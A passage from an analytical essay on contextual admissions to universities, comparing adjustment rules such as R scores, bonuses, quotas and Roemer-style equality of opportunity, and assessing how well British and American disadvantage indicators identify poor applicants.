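|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier | weak | 88% | 1.16 | 32.39 |
| Camille | strong | 78% | 1.16 | 34.08 |
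| Alexis | mixed | 87% | 1.16 | 34.40 |

If a university had six places for the 27 students in these classes, selecting by raw marks would give four places to the weak class, two to the mixed class and none to the strong class. Selecting by Z-scores would give two to each. Selecting by R scores would give one to the weak class, two to the mixed class and three to the strong class.

The R score adds points for having strong classmates. This makes sense for marks that teachers award locally, because it is harder to stand out among strong students. The SAT and A-levels are marked the same way for everyone, so strong classmates don't lower anyone's result, and a contextual score can treat them as an advantage. Because the R score corrects for differences in marking rather than opportunity, it conflicts with a contextual score when a strong class also has better teaching, for which the R score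 subtracts nothing. If strong classes contain more students from better-off families, as seems likely, the R score will favour those families on average.

The R score has one small allowance for circumstances. Since 2003, universities have added half a point for applicants to medicine who finished secondary school in a remote region. If Olivier qualified, and this course were his whole record, his score would rise to 32.89, still just below the 32.91 of Vincent, who came third in the strong class with 77%. For some years universities gave the same half point to International Baccalaureate students, until the correction for spread made it unnecessary.

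The guide acknowledges that z-scores rest on an unverifiable assumption that every class ought to have the same distribution of marks. In *Gouverner la sélection scolaire par un instrument*, Moulin, Laplante and colleagues object that the score has come to give more weight to the strength of the group and less to the student's rank, and that a question of fairness has become a technical choice. *La cote de rendement au collégial en question* (Moulin, Blain and Solé, 2026) examines injustices in how the score governs access to university programmes.

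### Bonuses, quotas and reweighting in Chile

*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any bonus there is a quota that selects exactly the same people, and vice versa, although people tend to regard a bonus as milder. A bonus raises everyone in a group together, so it never changes the order within the group. The college therefore admits the best applicants from each group, and it would admit the same people if it reserved as many places for each group as the bonus gave it. To convert a quota to a bonus, the college sets the bonus to the difference between the scores of the last person admitted from each group.

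A fixed bonus and a fixed quota give different results when the pool of applicants changes. The disadvantaged share of the class rises and falls with the strength of the applicants under a fixed bonus. A fixed quota keeps that share constant, but the bonus needed to meet it can become very large or disappear. Courts may also treat the two rules differently.

Mathioudakis and colleagues tested these rules on data from a popular engineering degree in Chile, where universities rank applicants by a weighted sum of school grades and national test scores. They used data on about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014 to estimate how scores predict first-year grades, and data on about 3,500 people who applied in 2017 to see how scores differ by income, type of school and gender. They then combined the two in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, to forecast who would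 get in under each rule and how well they would do. They used a computer to search for the rule with the best expected grades, after subtracting a penalty for any gap between the groups' admission rates.

The best bonuses were 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, so the income bonus equaled more than a quarter of the difference. Bonuses could remove nearly all of the gap in admission rates by income or school type, with little loss in expected first-year grades. When the researchers targeted all three characteristics at once, the bonuses fell to 16, 26 and 7, presumably because many applicants from public schools also have low incomes. An applicant with both of those characteristics would get 42 points for them.

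Reweighting worked less well for income and school type. Poorer applicants generally had lower scores on all the parts, so there was little to gain from moving weight between the parts. The university's weights were also some way from those that best predicted first-year results. The university gave 45% to mathematics and 30% to school grades, while the most predictive weights were 24% for mathematics and 48% for grades. The predictive weights come only from students who got in, nearly all of whom were probably good at mathematics, so they may understate how much mathematics would matter in a more mixed group.

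The conclusion that bonuses lower expected grades only slightly depends on the diagram's assumption that background affects first-year grades only through admission scores. Under that assumption, two applicants with the same scores have the same expected grades, whatever their circumstances, so a bonus can't improve the prediction of who will do well. It can only lower the expected grades of the admitted students, by a larger or smaller amount. Someone who thinks that disadvantage hides ability would reject the assumption.

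### Adjusting to predict better

The case for adjusting on grounds of prediction is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let q be an applicant's readiness for college, measured on the same scale as the SAT. Circumstances lower the result by b, and luck on the day moves it up or down by e. The result s is then

s = q − b + e

The college sees s and wants to know q. Its best estimate is

m + k(s + b − m)

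where m is the average readiness of the applicant's group and k is the reliability of the result, meaning the share of the variation within the group that reflects real differences in readiness. The formula is exact if readiness and luck both follow bell curves. The college adds b back to the result, works out how far this puts the applicant above the group's average, keeps only the reliable part of the difference and adds that to the average.

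Suppose an applicant scores 1400, the average readiness of their group is 1100, and k is 0.8. If the applicant's circumstances did not lower the score, their estimated readiness is 1100 + 0.8 × 300 = 1340. If circumstances lowered it by 60 points, the estimate is 1100 + 0.8 × 360 = 1388. Adding back the 60 points raises the estimate by 48, because the college can trust only 80% of any difference from the group average.

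Under this model, a test's unreliability alone does not justify helping disadvantaged applicants. Luck is as likely to raise a result as to lower it, but someone who scored well above average probably had some good luck, which is why the estimate with b = 0 is 1340 and not 1400. If another group has an average readiness of 1200, a member who also scores 1400 gets an estimate of 1200 + 0.8 × 200 = 1360, or 20 points more. If the test is also less reliable for the disadvantaged group, with a k of 0.6, the disadvantaged applicant's estimate falls to 1280. Noise alone therefore justifies a penalty for high scorers from the group with lower average readiness, so a bonus for disadvantaged applicants requires evidence that their circumstances systematically lowered their results.

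Mathioudakis and colleagues mention another argument based on noise, that if nobody can predict well who will succeed, colleges should rely less on test scores and give more chances to disadvantaged applicants. The model supports part of this. Between two members of the same group, a lead of 50 SAT points is worth 40 points of expected readiness when k is 0.8, but only 20 when k is 0.4. A college therefore gives up less expected readiness by passing over the higher scorer when the test is poor, but it still needs some other reason to do so.

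Now suppose A comes from the group with an average readiness of 1100 and a b of 60, and B from the group with an average of 1200 and a b of zero. A's estimate is 1388 and B's is 1200 + 0.8 × 250 = 1400, so B is slightly ahead. An applicant from B's group would need an SAT score of 1435 to match A's estimate, so the right bonus for A is 35 points, or a little under 0.6 of a point per percentile. On these figures, a college that cares only about prediction should give A this bonus but still choose B.

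Nobody can observe b. The college can see that A's group has an average SAT score of 1040. That could mean an average readiness of 1100 with 60 points taken off, or an average readiness of 1040 with nothing taken off. A's estimate is 1388 in the first case and 1328 in the second, and no amount of SAT data would let the college tell which case is true. Bad schooling probably lowers readiness as well as hiding it. For example, a student whose school never taught calculus is less ready for an engineering degree, however unfair the reason.

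Defenders can reply that colleges can check whether past students from disadvantaged backgrounds got better grades than other students with the same SAT score. In the example, applicants with 1400 should come out at 1388 if they belong to A's group and 1360 if they belong to B's, so A's group should do better by the equivalent of 28 points. If it does, the bonus is justified. Real studies of this kind disagree, partly because they measure disadvantage in different ways.

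Even if the two groups in such a study got equal grades at equal SAT scores, circumstances could still have lowered the scores of A's group. With these figures, equal grades would mean a b of 25, since 0.8 × 25 = 20 exactly cancels the 20 points that A's group loses through its lower average. Someone who wants only to predict grades can ignore the effect of circumstances on scores, because only the net difference matters for prediction, but it does matter to someone who thinks applicants deserve compensation for what circumstances took from them.

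The reply also leaves open what the college is trying to predict. First-year grades favour students who arrive well prepared. A student who needs a year to catch up might get poor grades at first but good ones by graduation, in which case a college that predicted final-year results would set a larger bonus.

### Retakes

Many American applicants take the test several times, but the argument about luck assumes that everyone takes it once. Many colleges also "superscore", combining each applicant's best result in each section. Suppose B got 730 in mathematics and 670 in the verbal section at the first attempt, a total of 1400, and 670 and 720 at the second, a total of 1390. Superscoring combines the 730 and the 720 to make 1450. If A could afford only one attempt and got 1400, B's whole lead comes from retaking. A college that counted only the best single sitting would give both applicants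 1400.

Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026) modeled this in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*. In their model, students decide how much to study for each section, see their results and then decide whether to try again. Both studying and retaking are less of a burden for richer students. They proved that if two students are equally able, the one who can retake has the higher expected score, a difference they call the access premium. They also proved that superscoring widens the gap between rich and poor if the rich take the test more often. But counting the best single sitting requires students to prepare for every section at once, and some able students who can't manage that will not apply. Which rule gives the college the better class depends on how many such students there are.

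They then simulated 10,000 students using College Board data from 2025. Under superscoring, 95.3% of the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47.4% of the poorest fifth. The simulated college admitted the top 5% by score, and the researchers could compare this group with the top 5% by true ability.

They tried three corrections. One subtracts the average number of points that luck adds for a given number of attempts. Another, the "variance tax", takes a weighted average of the student's best and worst totals, with more weight on the best. With a weight of 0.7 on the best, B would get 1397 and fall just behind A. The third, the "Contextual Correction", subtracts a different number of points from each wealth group's superscores, so that able applicants have a similar chance of rejection in every group. Because everyone in a group loses the same amount, this correction gives students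 no reason to change how they study.

| Wealth group | Share of the truly ablest 5% | Admitted, superscoring | Admitted, wealth correction | Able but rejected, superscoring | Able but rejected, wealth correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 5.0% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 76.0% | 16.0% |
| Second fifth | 10.6% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle fifth | 16.2% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
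| Fourth fifth | 21.8% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Richest fifth | 46.4% | 52.4% | 46.4% | 8.6% | 15.1% |

These percentages represent small numbers of people. Of 10,000 students, the top 5% by ability is 500, of whom 25 come from the poorest fifth. Superscoring misses 19 of those 25, and the wealth correction misses four. But the wealth correction raises the number of able students wrongly rejected from the richest fifth from about 20 to 35. Across all groups, superscoring misses 76 of the 500, the wealth correction 69 and the variance tax 58, although the variance tax still misses 16 of the 25 from the poorest fifth. A college that cared only about prediction would choose the variance tax, while one that wanted equally able people to have equal chances would choose the wealth correction.

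Superscoring accounts for little of the poorest group's trouble, because counting the best single sitting also misses 19 of the 25. The main cause in the simulation seems to be that poor students can't afford to prepare as much. A real college would also find the wealth correction hard to set, because it sees only scores, while the researchers know how able their simulated students are and can adjust the points until the errors match. The college would have to estimate the effect of wealth from later grades, which raises all the difficulties of estimating b.

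### Adjusting to make the competition fair

Some people would favour A even if B were certain to get better grades, because A had more to overcome. The economist John Roemer has given this idea a precise form. For Roemer (2002), a policy levels the playing field when people's outcomes depend, as far as possible, only on their effort and not on their circumstances, which are the things for which society does not hold them responsible.

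To apply this, researchers choose which circumstances count, then divide the population into "types" of people with roughly the same circumstances. Roemer's example splits parental education into three levels. Effort is hard to observe, so Roemer measures it by a person's rank within their type. On this view, two people who each did better than 90% of their own type have tried equally hard, even if their results are far apart. In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer says the aim is to make the distribution of outcomes as similar as possible across types. Allowing inequality within a type reflects the belief that people who try harder should do better.

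A's group has an average SAT score of 1040 and B's has an average of 1200. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180. A is then 2 standard deviations above the group's average and ahead of about 98% of the group, while B is 1.4 above and ahead of about 92%. On this ground, A should get the last available place, and B would have needed 1560 to draw level. A's bonus is 160 points, the whole difference between the two groups' averages. That is more than four times the 35-point bonus on the ground of prediction, which would give the place to B.

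The Strivers index also belongs here, although its supporters often defended it as a guide to potential. It ignored differences between the groups' averages, which matter a lot for predicting grades.

There is a similar contrast in the British debate. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Fair admission to universities in England* (2021), Vikki Boliver, a sociologist at Durham University, and her colleagues distinguish two ideas of fairness. Under "meritocratic equality of opportunity", fairness means treating everyone the same, and places go to the most highly qualified applicants whatever their background, so B would get the place. Under "meritocratic equity of opportunity", selectors judge qualifications in light of the circumstances in which applicants earned them, so A might get it instead.

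When Boliver interviewed the people responsible for admissions at 17 English universities, most thought of fairness mainly in the first way. They had some sympathy for the second but described resistance within their institutions to lowering entry requirements. Opinion has since moved towards lowering them. Boliver and Jones cite an analysis of the plans that 25 selective English universities sent to the regulator after it set new targets for access. All 25 promised to use contextual data, and 19 planned to introduce, keep or extend lower entry requirements.

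Equity of opportunity, defined in this way, can be justified by either prediction or fair competition. A university that adopts the policy without saying which justification it is using won't know how large the reduction should be, or whether poor degree results would be a reason to drop the policy.

The most common objection is that this is unfair to high achievers from advantaged homes. In 2015 the Russell Group, which represents leading British research universities, said that "routine use of differential offers raises serious questions about fairness", as Boliver and Jones recall. B may have worked very hard for 1450, and neither applicant chose how educated their parents were.

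The reply is that the unadjusted ranking also awards places partly for things nobody chose, so B can't object to that in the adjustment without also giving up part of the 50-point lead. B still gets credit for beating other people with the same advantages, since an applicant from B's group with 1560 would draw level with A, and one with 1570 would get the place. The reply is a good one if B really had the advantages that the score records, but not if B lives in a comfortable neighbourhood and spent two years looking after a sick father, because the college is then comparing B with the wrong people.

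Who gets the place also matters to patients, who want competent doctors, and to taxpayers, who don't want to pay for students who fail. Roemer treats even IQ as a circumstance, and a reviewer in Times Higher Education pointed out that, taken literally, his theory suggests that examiners should mark effort. Few patients would want surgeons chosen for their effort. A college can meet much of this concern by using prediction to set a minimum and fair competition to choose among those who reach it. If the course needs a readiness of 1300, both A and B are comfortably above it, and the college can give A the place without much risk. This seems more honest than using a single bonus for both purposes.

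A deeper difficulty is that effort itself depends on circumstances. Children learn to work hard from parents and teachers, and studying is easier in a quiet room. Ranking people within their type partly corrects for this. If students in A's group study for five hours a week on average and those in B's for twelve, studying for eight hours counts as hard work in A's group but not in B's. The seven-hour difference between the averages is treated as circumstance. Roemer also argues that a society can decide which circumstances to compensate for without first settling the problem of free will.

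Roemer's method still counts every unmeasured circumstance as effort. If two students have parents with the same education but only one has a tutor, the tutored student will probably rank higher and get credit for having tried harder. A researcher can add more circumstances, but the types soon become too small to use. Five circumstances with three levels each make 243 types, so a college with 4,000 applicants would have about 16 people in each on average. With enough detail, every applicant would be the only member of their type and couldn't be compared with anyone. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer, 2024), the researcher still has to identify which circumstances are important before calculating anything. Two colleges could disagree about that choice and rank the same applicants differently without either making an error.

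### Extra places

Lee's framework tries to avoid the objection about high achievers by leaving their places alone. The university first admits people on their raw results, as usual, and the score of the last person admitted becomes the threshold. It then adds a correction to the results of everyone else:

correction = α × (0.5 − S)

S is the applicant's socioeconomic rank in the national population, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and α sets the strength of the correction. Anyone whose corrected result reaches the threshold gets an additional place. Lee wants national ranks because an applicant pool can be unusually rich. If students were ranked within such a pool, one at the 60th percentile nationally might fall in the bottom tenth and get a large correction despite coming from a better-off family than most. An expert body would publish simulations for different values of α,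 the government would set limits on cost, and each university would choose a value within those limits.

Lee tried the idea on the mathematics results of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds in PISA 2022, an international test, treating the top 10% as regular admissions. The threshold was 666.62 points, which 638 students reached. An α of 5 added four students, an α of 10 added six and an α of 15 added nine. All of them necessarily came from the poorer half of the population, because only that half can receive a positive correction.

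The figures don't support Lee's conclusion that overlooked talent of this kind is rare and that cautious settings don't explain the small numbers. The number of extra students rose roughly in line with α, and even at an α of 15 the poorest student in the country would get only 7.5 points. Lee reports that a difference of one standard deviation in socioeconomic status goes with several dozen points. A larger α would presumably have found more students, but the simulation can't show whether they would have coped, since it contains no later results.

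With extra places, B could keep the place and A could also get one, if α were high enough. A has an S of 0.2 and gets a correction of 0.3 × α, so α would have to be about 167 to raise A from 1400 to 1450. B would have no reason to complain. But the college has to pay for the extra place and could have offered it to anyone. Under the ordinary ranking, it would have gone to the next applicant in line, perhaps someone with 1440, who now loses it to A.

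## Does the score identify the right people?

An adjustment rule helps disadvantaged applicants only if the score identifies them. This depends on the score's measurement validity, meaning how well it captures the disadvantage it is meant to measure. British universities rely heavily on postcodes, so they often infer an applicant's circumstances from a neighbourhood average, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. A neighbourhood can be much poorer than the rest of the country even though most of its residents are not poor, and many poor people live elsewhere.

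Take 1,000 invented applicants, 200 of them poor, and a university that flags everyone from a deprived area.

| | Flagged area | Unflagged area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not poor | 280 | 520 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The university is right that the flagged areas are poorer, since 30% of applicants there are poor, compared with 13% elsewhere. But the flag misses 80 of the 200 poor applicants, a false negative rate of 40%. It also includes 280 of the 800 applicants who are not poor, a false positive rate of 35%.

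Some researchers use "false positives" for a different figure, the share of flagged applicants who are not poor. Here that is 280 out of 400, or 70%. If a university gives lower offers to everyone it flags, 70% of those offers go to people who aren't poor, so it should worry most about this figure.

That share also rises when fewer poor people apply. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were poor and the flag had the same error rates, it would flag 60 of them and 315 of the other 900, so 84% of flagged applicants would not be poor. Most published figures describe all schoolchildren, so they probably overstate how accurate flags are at selective universities, where a smaller share of applicants are poor.

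### How the British indicators compare

*Measuring Disadvantage* (Jerrim, 2021), a report for the Sutton Trust, provides the most useful comparison with household income. It uses a long-running survey in which the parents of 7,439 children in England reported their income six times between infancy and age 14. Jerrim counted the poorest fifth over the whole period as poor, then found the cut-off on each indicator that best limited both missing poor children and wrongly identifying others as poor. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other figures.

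| Indicator | Correlation with long-run poverty | Children flagged | Poor children missed | False positive rate | Flagged children who are not poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family income in a single year | 0.73 | 34% | 14% | 21% | about 50% |
| Share of school years on free meals | 0.68 | 33% | 26% | 20% | about 55% |
| ACORN | 0.56 | 41% | 24% | 31% | about 60% |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation | 0.47 | 34% | 27% | 30% | about 60% |
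| POLAR | 0.22 | 54% | 39% | 48% | about 75% |
| TUNDRA | 0.17 | 49% | 52% | 42% | about 80% |

About 77% of the children POLAR flags are not poor, so Jerrim's text must be wrong to describe POLAR's 48% as that share. Out of 100 children, POLAR flags 54. These include 61% of the 20 poor children, or about 12, which leaves about 42 who are not poor. The 48% is close to the share of non-poor children whom POLAR flags.

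Some of this error is unavoidable at these cut-offs. If a flag covers 34 of every 100 children, at least 14 of those 34 must come from outside the poorest fifth, and many of them are presumably only a little better off.

ACORN probably does best among the postcode measures because it describes areas of about 15 households, compared with about 650 households for the Index of Multiple Deprivation and about 7,500 people for POLAR. POLAR also measures how many young people go to university rather than how many are poor, so a poor London neighbourhood that sends many teenagers to university looks advantaged. This may be why Jerrim found that POLAR understates poverty among ethnic minority students, Londoners, renters and the children of young mothers.

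The higher education news site Wonkhe replied that POLAR finds places that have sent few people to university, as its designers intended, and that a university may want to target those places. This is a good argument for using POLAR to decide which schools to visit. But Wonkhe agreed that no area measure is good enough for decisions about individuals.

In *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access*, Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui (2022) tested the same kinds of indicator on a much larger sample, using the records of 1.14 million pupils in England. They compared the indicators with whether each pupil had been eligible for free school meals at any time in the previous six years, instead of with income. They tried a narrow cut-off (the most disadvantaged fifth of areas or schools) and a wide one (the most disadvantaged two fifths).

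| Indicator | Free-meal pupils missed, narrow | Flagged pupils never on free meals, narrow | Free-meal pupils missed, wide | Flagged pupils never on free meals, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR and TUNDRA | 70% | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation | 55% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Schools with the most free-meal pupils | 60% | 50% | 34% | 61% |
| Schools with the lowest GCSE results or staying-on rates | 70% | 63% | 45% | 67% |

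ACORN's two most deprived categories missed 28% of free-meal pupils, and 57% of the pupils in them had never been on free meals.

These figures support only part of the Universities UK guide's ranking, which puts individual indicators first, school data second and area data last. Individual indicators do identify poor pupils best, but a school's low results identify them about as badly as POLAR does, and a high share of free-meal pupils at a school does no better than the Index of Multiple Deprivation. Universities UK could answer that school results measure a different disadvantage. The accountants' daughter whose school had no physics teacher isn't poor, but she missed two years of physics, so flagging her is an error only if the score is supposed to measure poverty.

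Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui think that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A flag that misses some poor applicants still helps those it finds, but one that picks many better-off applicants can give them the limited places. They warn that bad indicators could even make a university's intake less diverse. That seems unlikely at a selective university. In the example with 100 poor applicants, the flag picks about five better-off people for every poor one, so it would reduce diversity only if the university already had fewer than five better-off students for each poor student. The ratio could be less favourable among those admitted, since flagged applicants who are better off probably have higher grades. Missing a poor applicant also does some harm, because she may lose her place to someone who got a lower offer by mistake.

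### What free school meals and income miss

Free school meals are the best indicator that most universities can get, but until the summer of 2026 many poor families in England earned too much to qualify. A family on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, generally had to earn less than £7,400 a year after tax. *Registration for Free School Meals (FSM)* (Campbell, Cooper and Joseph, 2025) analysed the same survey as Jerrim and found that at most ages, most poor children were not entitled to the meals. The 2022 study treats poor children without a free-meal record as not disadvantaged, so it somewhat overstates the errors of area measures.

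Other families qualify for free school meals but never register. Local authorities and schools told Campbell and colleagues about parents who were ashamed to apply, spoke little English or couldn't manage an online form. A fifth of very disadvantaged children who met the criteria in both primary and secondary school were not consistently registered. Eligible children were also less likely to be registered if few of their schoolmates were, so free-meal records may be least complete for poor children at better-off schools.

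The gap between poverty and registration for free school meals differs by ethnicity. In 2019, an estimated 55% of Pakistani and Bangladeshi children aged about four to seven were in poverty, but only 16% were registered. Among white children, an estimated 22% were in poverty and 16% were registered. Every child of that age at a state school in England gets a free lunch anyway, which gives parents less reason to register, so the gap may be smaller among teenagers.

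Campbell and colleagues also found that 27% of children registered for free meals got five good GCSEs including English and maths, compared with 43% of those entitled but not registered, 43% of other poor children and 68% of children not in poverty. Registered children tend to be the most deprived, and the researchers suspect that the label itself may do some harm, since teachers expected less of them. Poor children without a free-meal record are more likely than registered children to get the grades to apply to university, so they will make up a larger share of poor applicants than of poor children overall.

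Since September 2026, all children in England whose households receive Universal Credit have qualified for free school meals, whatever their parents earn, according to School Food Review (2026), a coalition of food and children's organisations that welcomed the change. About 500,000 more children became eligible, according to *'Two tier' free school meals system risks 'holiday hunger'* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026). The indicator will now include many families who used to be just over the income limit, but it will also be less specific. Siblings with the same parents on the same income may also have different free-meal records if one left school before the change.

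Free school meal eligibility had already become a less precise measure of current low income. Under temporary protections, families who qualified at any point after April 2018 kept their entitlement even if their income rose, and the share of pupils recorded as eligible rose from 14% in 2018 to 25%. Universities could separate the poorest families from the newly eligible ones if they received the right data. The Department for Education's *Providing free school meals to families with no recourse to public funds* (2022, updated October 2026) already distinguishes "targeted" from "expanded" income thresholds.

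Household income would avoid the problem of families who don't claim, but a single year's figure can mislead if, for example, a self-employed father had an unusually bad or good year. Income also leaves out wealth. Two families may each live on £25,000 a year, but one rents while the other owns its house and has grandparents who pay for a tutor.

Most of these indicators are best suited to 18-year-olds who went to school in Britain. UCAS supplies schools' free-meal records only for applicants aged 18 and 19. A 35-year-old's postcode shows where she lives now, which may be very different from where she grew up. Universities UK warns that POLAR does not reliably capture disadvantage among mature students. Applicants who went to school abroad have neither a free-meal record nor a British school average. A refugee who arrived at 17 may be among the most disadvantaged applicants without any sign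 of it in the official data.

### Asking the applicant

Universities can fill some of these gaps by asking applicants directly. On the UCAS form, applicants can declare that they have been in care, are refugees, are estranged from their families or look after a relative. Universities UK puts all of these in its high-reliability group even though they start as self-declarations. This makes sense if "reliable" means that a true answer is strong evidence of disadvantage, since few people who spent their childhood in care had an easy time at school. But an answer may be false, and some are harder to check than others. Local authorities have records of who was in care, but looking after a relative is not an official status, so a university would have to check such claims one at a time.

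Parental education is weaker on both counts. Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui cite research finding that about 80% of young people in England, and more than two thirds of recent graduates, have no parent with a degree. The indicator therefore covers most of the population, including many financially comfortable families. It is also nearly impossible to check, because no document proves that a parent lacks a degree. Some applicants don't know what qualifications their parents hold, and those with step-parents may not know whose qualifications to report.

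Some people also underreport hardship. On the UC Davis scale, about one in six of those who said they were not disadvantaged scored as disadvantaged. Some may have compared themselves with poorer neighbours, and others may have disliked the word "disadvantaged". A score that depends on applicants describing themselves as disadvantaged will miss these people and favour applicants whose advisers tell them what to disclose.

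Applicants have more reason to exaggerate when more is at stake. A false claim about parental education might win a summer school place or a two-grade reduction in an offer, and Jerrim recommends the indicator only for lower-stakes decisions such as summer school places. Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college with a free foundation year, asked for letters from parents' employers and made applicants promise to repay the full cost if they had lied. Employers' letters could not confirm other claims, such as that an applicant had no tutor, and Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui were unsure that the college's approach could work on a large scale.

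There is little evidence on how often people game the score. Jerrim notes that applicants could give a relative's postcode. Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui suggest that better-off families might rent or buy homes in areas that qualify, as some already do to get into good schools. Neither study includes a count of cases. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a university that doesn't check addresses wouldn't find false ones. A researcher with access to English state schools' records of pupils' home postcodes could compare them with the postcodes on application forms.

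### The College Board's evidence for Landscape

Howell, Hurwitz and colleagues (2022) made the College Board's case for the accuracy of Landscape's neighbourhood figures in *Educational Context Matters*. They acknowledged that there was no universally accepted standard to test the figures against, so they surveyed admissions readers, more than 80% of whom valued the school and neighbourhood data for their credibility. They also sorted students into ten groups by neighbourhood and checked whether other signs of disadvantage followed the same order.

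| | Least disadvantaged tenth of neighbourhoods | Most disadvantaged tenth |
|---|---|---|
| SAT takers with parental income under $65,300 | about 10% | nearly 85% |
| Average SAT score | 1185 | 892 |
| School leavers who earned a bachelor's degree within six years | about 65% | 17% |

The income row is the best evidence, because it uses tax records for individual families, whereas Landscape contained only the neighbourhood's median income. The degree row is much weaker, because Landscape already counted predicted enrolment at four-year colleges, so neighbourhoods with a bad score were bound to produce fewer graduates. Howell and colleagues also note that maps of Landscape and the Social Vulnerability Index, which the US public health agency designed for disasters and epidemics, look much alike. Both rely heavily on the same census survey, so they would look alike even if the survey described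 some neighbourhoods badly.

Agreement of this kind shows that Landscape was measuring something real about places, but not how often it misclassified individual students. Even at the extremes, about one student in ten from the least disadvantaged neighbourhoods had a family income under $65,300, and about one in seven from the most disadvantaged had more than that. Mistakes are probably more common in the middle, where neighbourhoods are more mixed. The College Board had the tax data to report, as Jerrim did, how many poor students the tool missed and how many of the students it marked as disadvantaged were not poor.

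Nor can any of these comparisons settle whether low SAT scores in poor neighbourhoods hide ability or reflect weaker preparation.

### Cut-offs, double counting and combinations

A wider cut-off on an indicator misses fewer disadvantaged applicants but wrongly flags more of the others. When Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui widened the cut-off on the Index of Multiple Deprivation from the most deprived fifth of areas to the most deprived two fifths, the share of free-school-meal pupils it missed fell from 55% to 30%, but the share of flagged pupils who had never been on free school meals rose from 50% to 60%. Universities usually use the bottom fifth or two fifths of an index, and Jerrim complains that they give little reason for choosing those cut-offs. He sets his own by treating the two error rates as equally bad, which would not satisfy someone who mainly fears wasting places on better-off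 applicants.

Any cut-off also separates people who are nearly identical. A university can soften this by reducing its offer more when the evidence of disadvantage is better. According to the Sutton Trust, the University of Nottingham usually lowers its offer by one grade for applicants who qualify on area measures and by two for those eligible for free school meals. A mistake based on a postcode therefore changes the offer by one grade rather than two.

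Universities can also combine indicators. Suppose a second indicator has the same error rates as the flag in the first table, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Poor applicants missed | Non-poor applicants flagged | Flagged applicants who are not poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Either of two | 16% | 58% | 73% |
| Both of two | 64% | 12% | 58% |

Flagging applicants who meet either indicator identifies most of the poor applicants, but also flags more than half of those who are not poor. If applicants must meet both, a larger share of those flagged are poor, but nearly two thirds of poor applicants are missed.

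Two indicators based on the same postcode tend to misclassify the same applicants. If a rich family lives on the edge of a poor estate, POLAR and the Index of Multiple Deprivation will probably both be wrong about it, so the second adds little information. In a points system, the family gets credit twice for one misleading address. Three of the six sources in Cardiff's score come from the postcode. Jerrim advises universities to use either the Index of Multiple Deprivation or its index of child poverty, but not both, because the second is part of the first.

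A score can reasonably count both family poverty and area poverty, even though they overlap, because a poor child in a poor area may have a harder time than a poor child in a rich one. A university could test whether a second indicator should add points by checking whether it predicts hardship among applicants with the same result on the first.

Adding indicators can also weaken a good one. Jerrim tested a composite from the Institute for Fiscal Studies that combines free school meals at 16 with area and census data. It missed fewer poor children than the free-meal history did (21% against 26%), but it wrongly flagged more children who were not poor (32% against 20%), and its correlation with poverty was only 0.51.

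The Sutton Trust used to give equal weight to five criteria when choosing students for its own programmes. Its director of programmes, Laura Bruce, wrote that students who met more of the criteria tended to have lower household incomes. This is mildly encouraging, although the incomes were self-reported. After Jerrim's findings, she planned to give free school meals and ACORN more weight.

Combining indicators also makes a score harder for applicants to check, as with Cardiff's unpublished points. If one of the indicators is ACORN, even the university can't fully explain the score, because the company that sells ACORN doesn't publish its method. Publishing the weights would help applicants, but families would also learn which false answers would earn the most points. That risk is a reason to give the most points to facts that someone other than the applicant can confirm. It is not a good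 reason to keep the weights secret, since families who pay for advice are likely to work them out before others do.

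## How do people admitted with an adjustment perform?

Suppose the university lowers its offer to AAB for Megan, and she joins a course where most of her classmates got AAA. Supporters of the adjustment predict that she will do better than the other students who got AAB, because her grades understate what she can do with proper teaching. Critics say the university has set her up to struggle on a course designed for stronger entrants.

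Both predictions could be right, since Megan could do better than the other students with AAB and still finish below the class average. The first is about predictive validity, or how well a record predicts later performance, and testing it requires comparing students with equal grades. Testing the second requires comparing Megan with the whole class or, better, with what would have happened to her if the university had turned her down.

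In *What do students think of contextual admissions* (2019), a survey by the higher education think tank HEPI, 54% of students thought entrants with lower grades would keep up and 38% thought they wouldn't.

Students who enter with lower grades are somewhat less likely to complete their degrees and much less likely to get a good degree (a first or an upper second). Boliver and Jones cite earlier research on selective British universities in which 80% of students who entered with BCC completed their degrees, against 88% of those with AAB. Good degrees went to 46% of the BCC entrants and 75% of the AAB entrants.

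### Durham

The most detailed British evidence comes from Durham, where Boliver and Jones analysed the records of 11,392 UK students who entered between 2018 and 2020. Both work for the university, which agreed in advance not to oversee their analysis. They sorted the students into four groups. General contextual entrants had qualified for a reduced offer on Durham's published criteria, while scheme entrants had earned theirs through a summer school or access programme. Most of the others had met a standard offer, and the rest were "near misses", admitted despite falling short of one.

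Contextual entrants of both kinds made up 17.2% of the intake in 2018 and 26.6% in 2020. Over the same period, the share of students from the two fifths of areas with the lowest university participation rose from 15.4% to 22.3%. The share from the two most deprived fifths of neighbourhoods rose less, from 16.3% to 19.5%, and the share from state schools fell from 60.7% to 57.9%. Boliver and Jones suspect that a policy aimed at the regulator's preferred postcode measure may have neglected other disadvantaged groups.

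Among entrants with A-levels, 44.7% of general contextual entrants and 59.1% of scheme entrants got grades below the standard offer for their course. Fewer (12.7% and 30.9%) had predicted grades below it, so the reduction mattered more when results came out in August than when Durham was making offers. Without the reduction, Durham might still have admitted some of these students as near misses.

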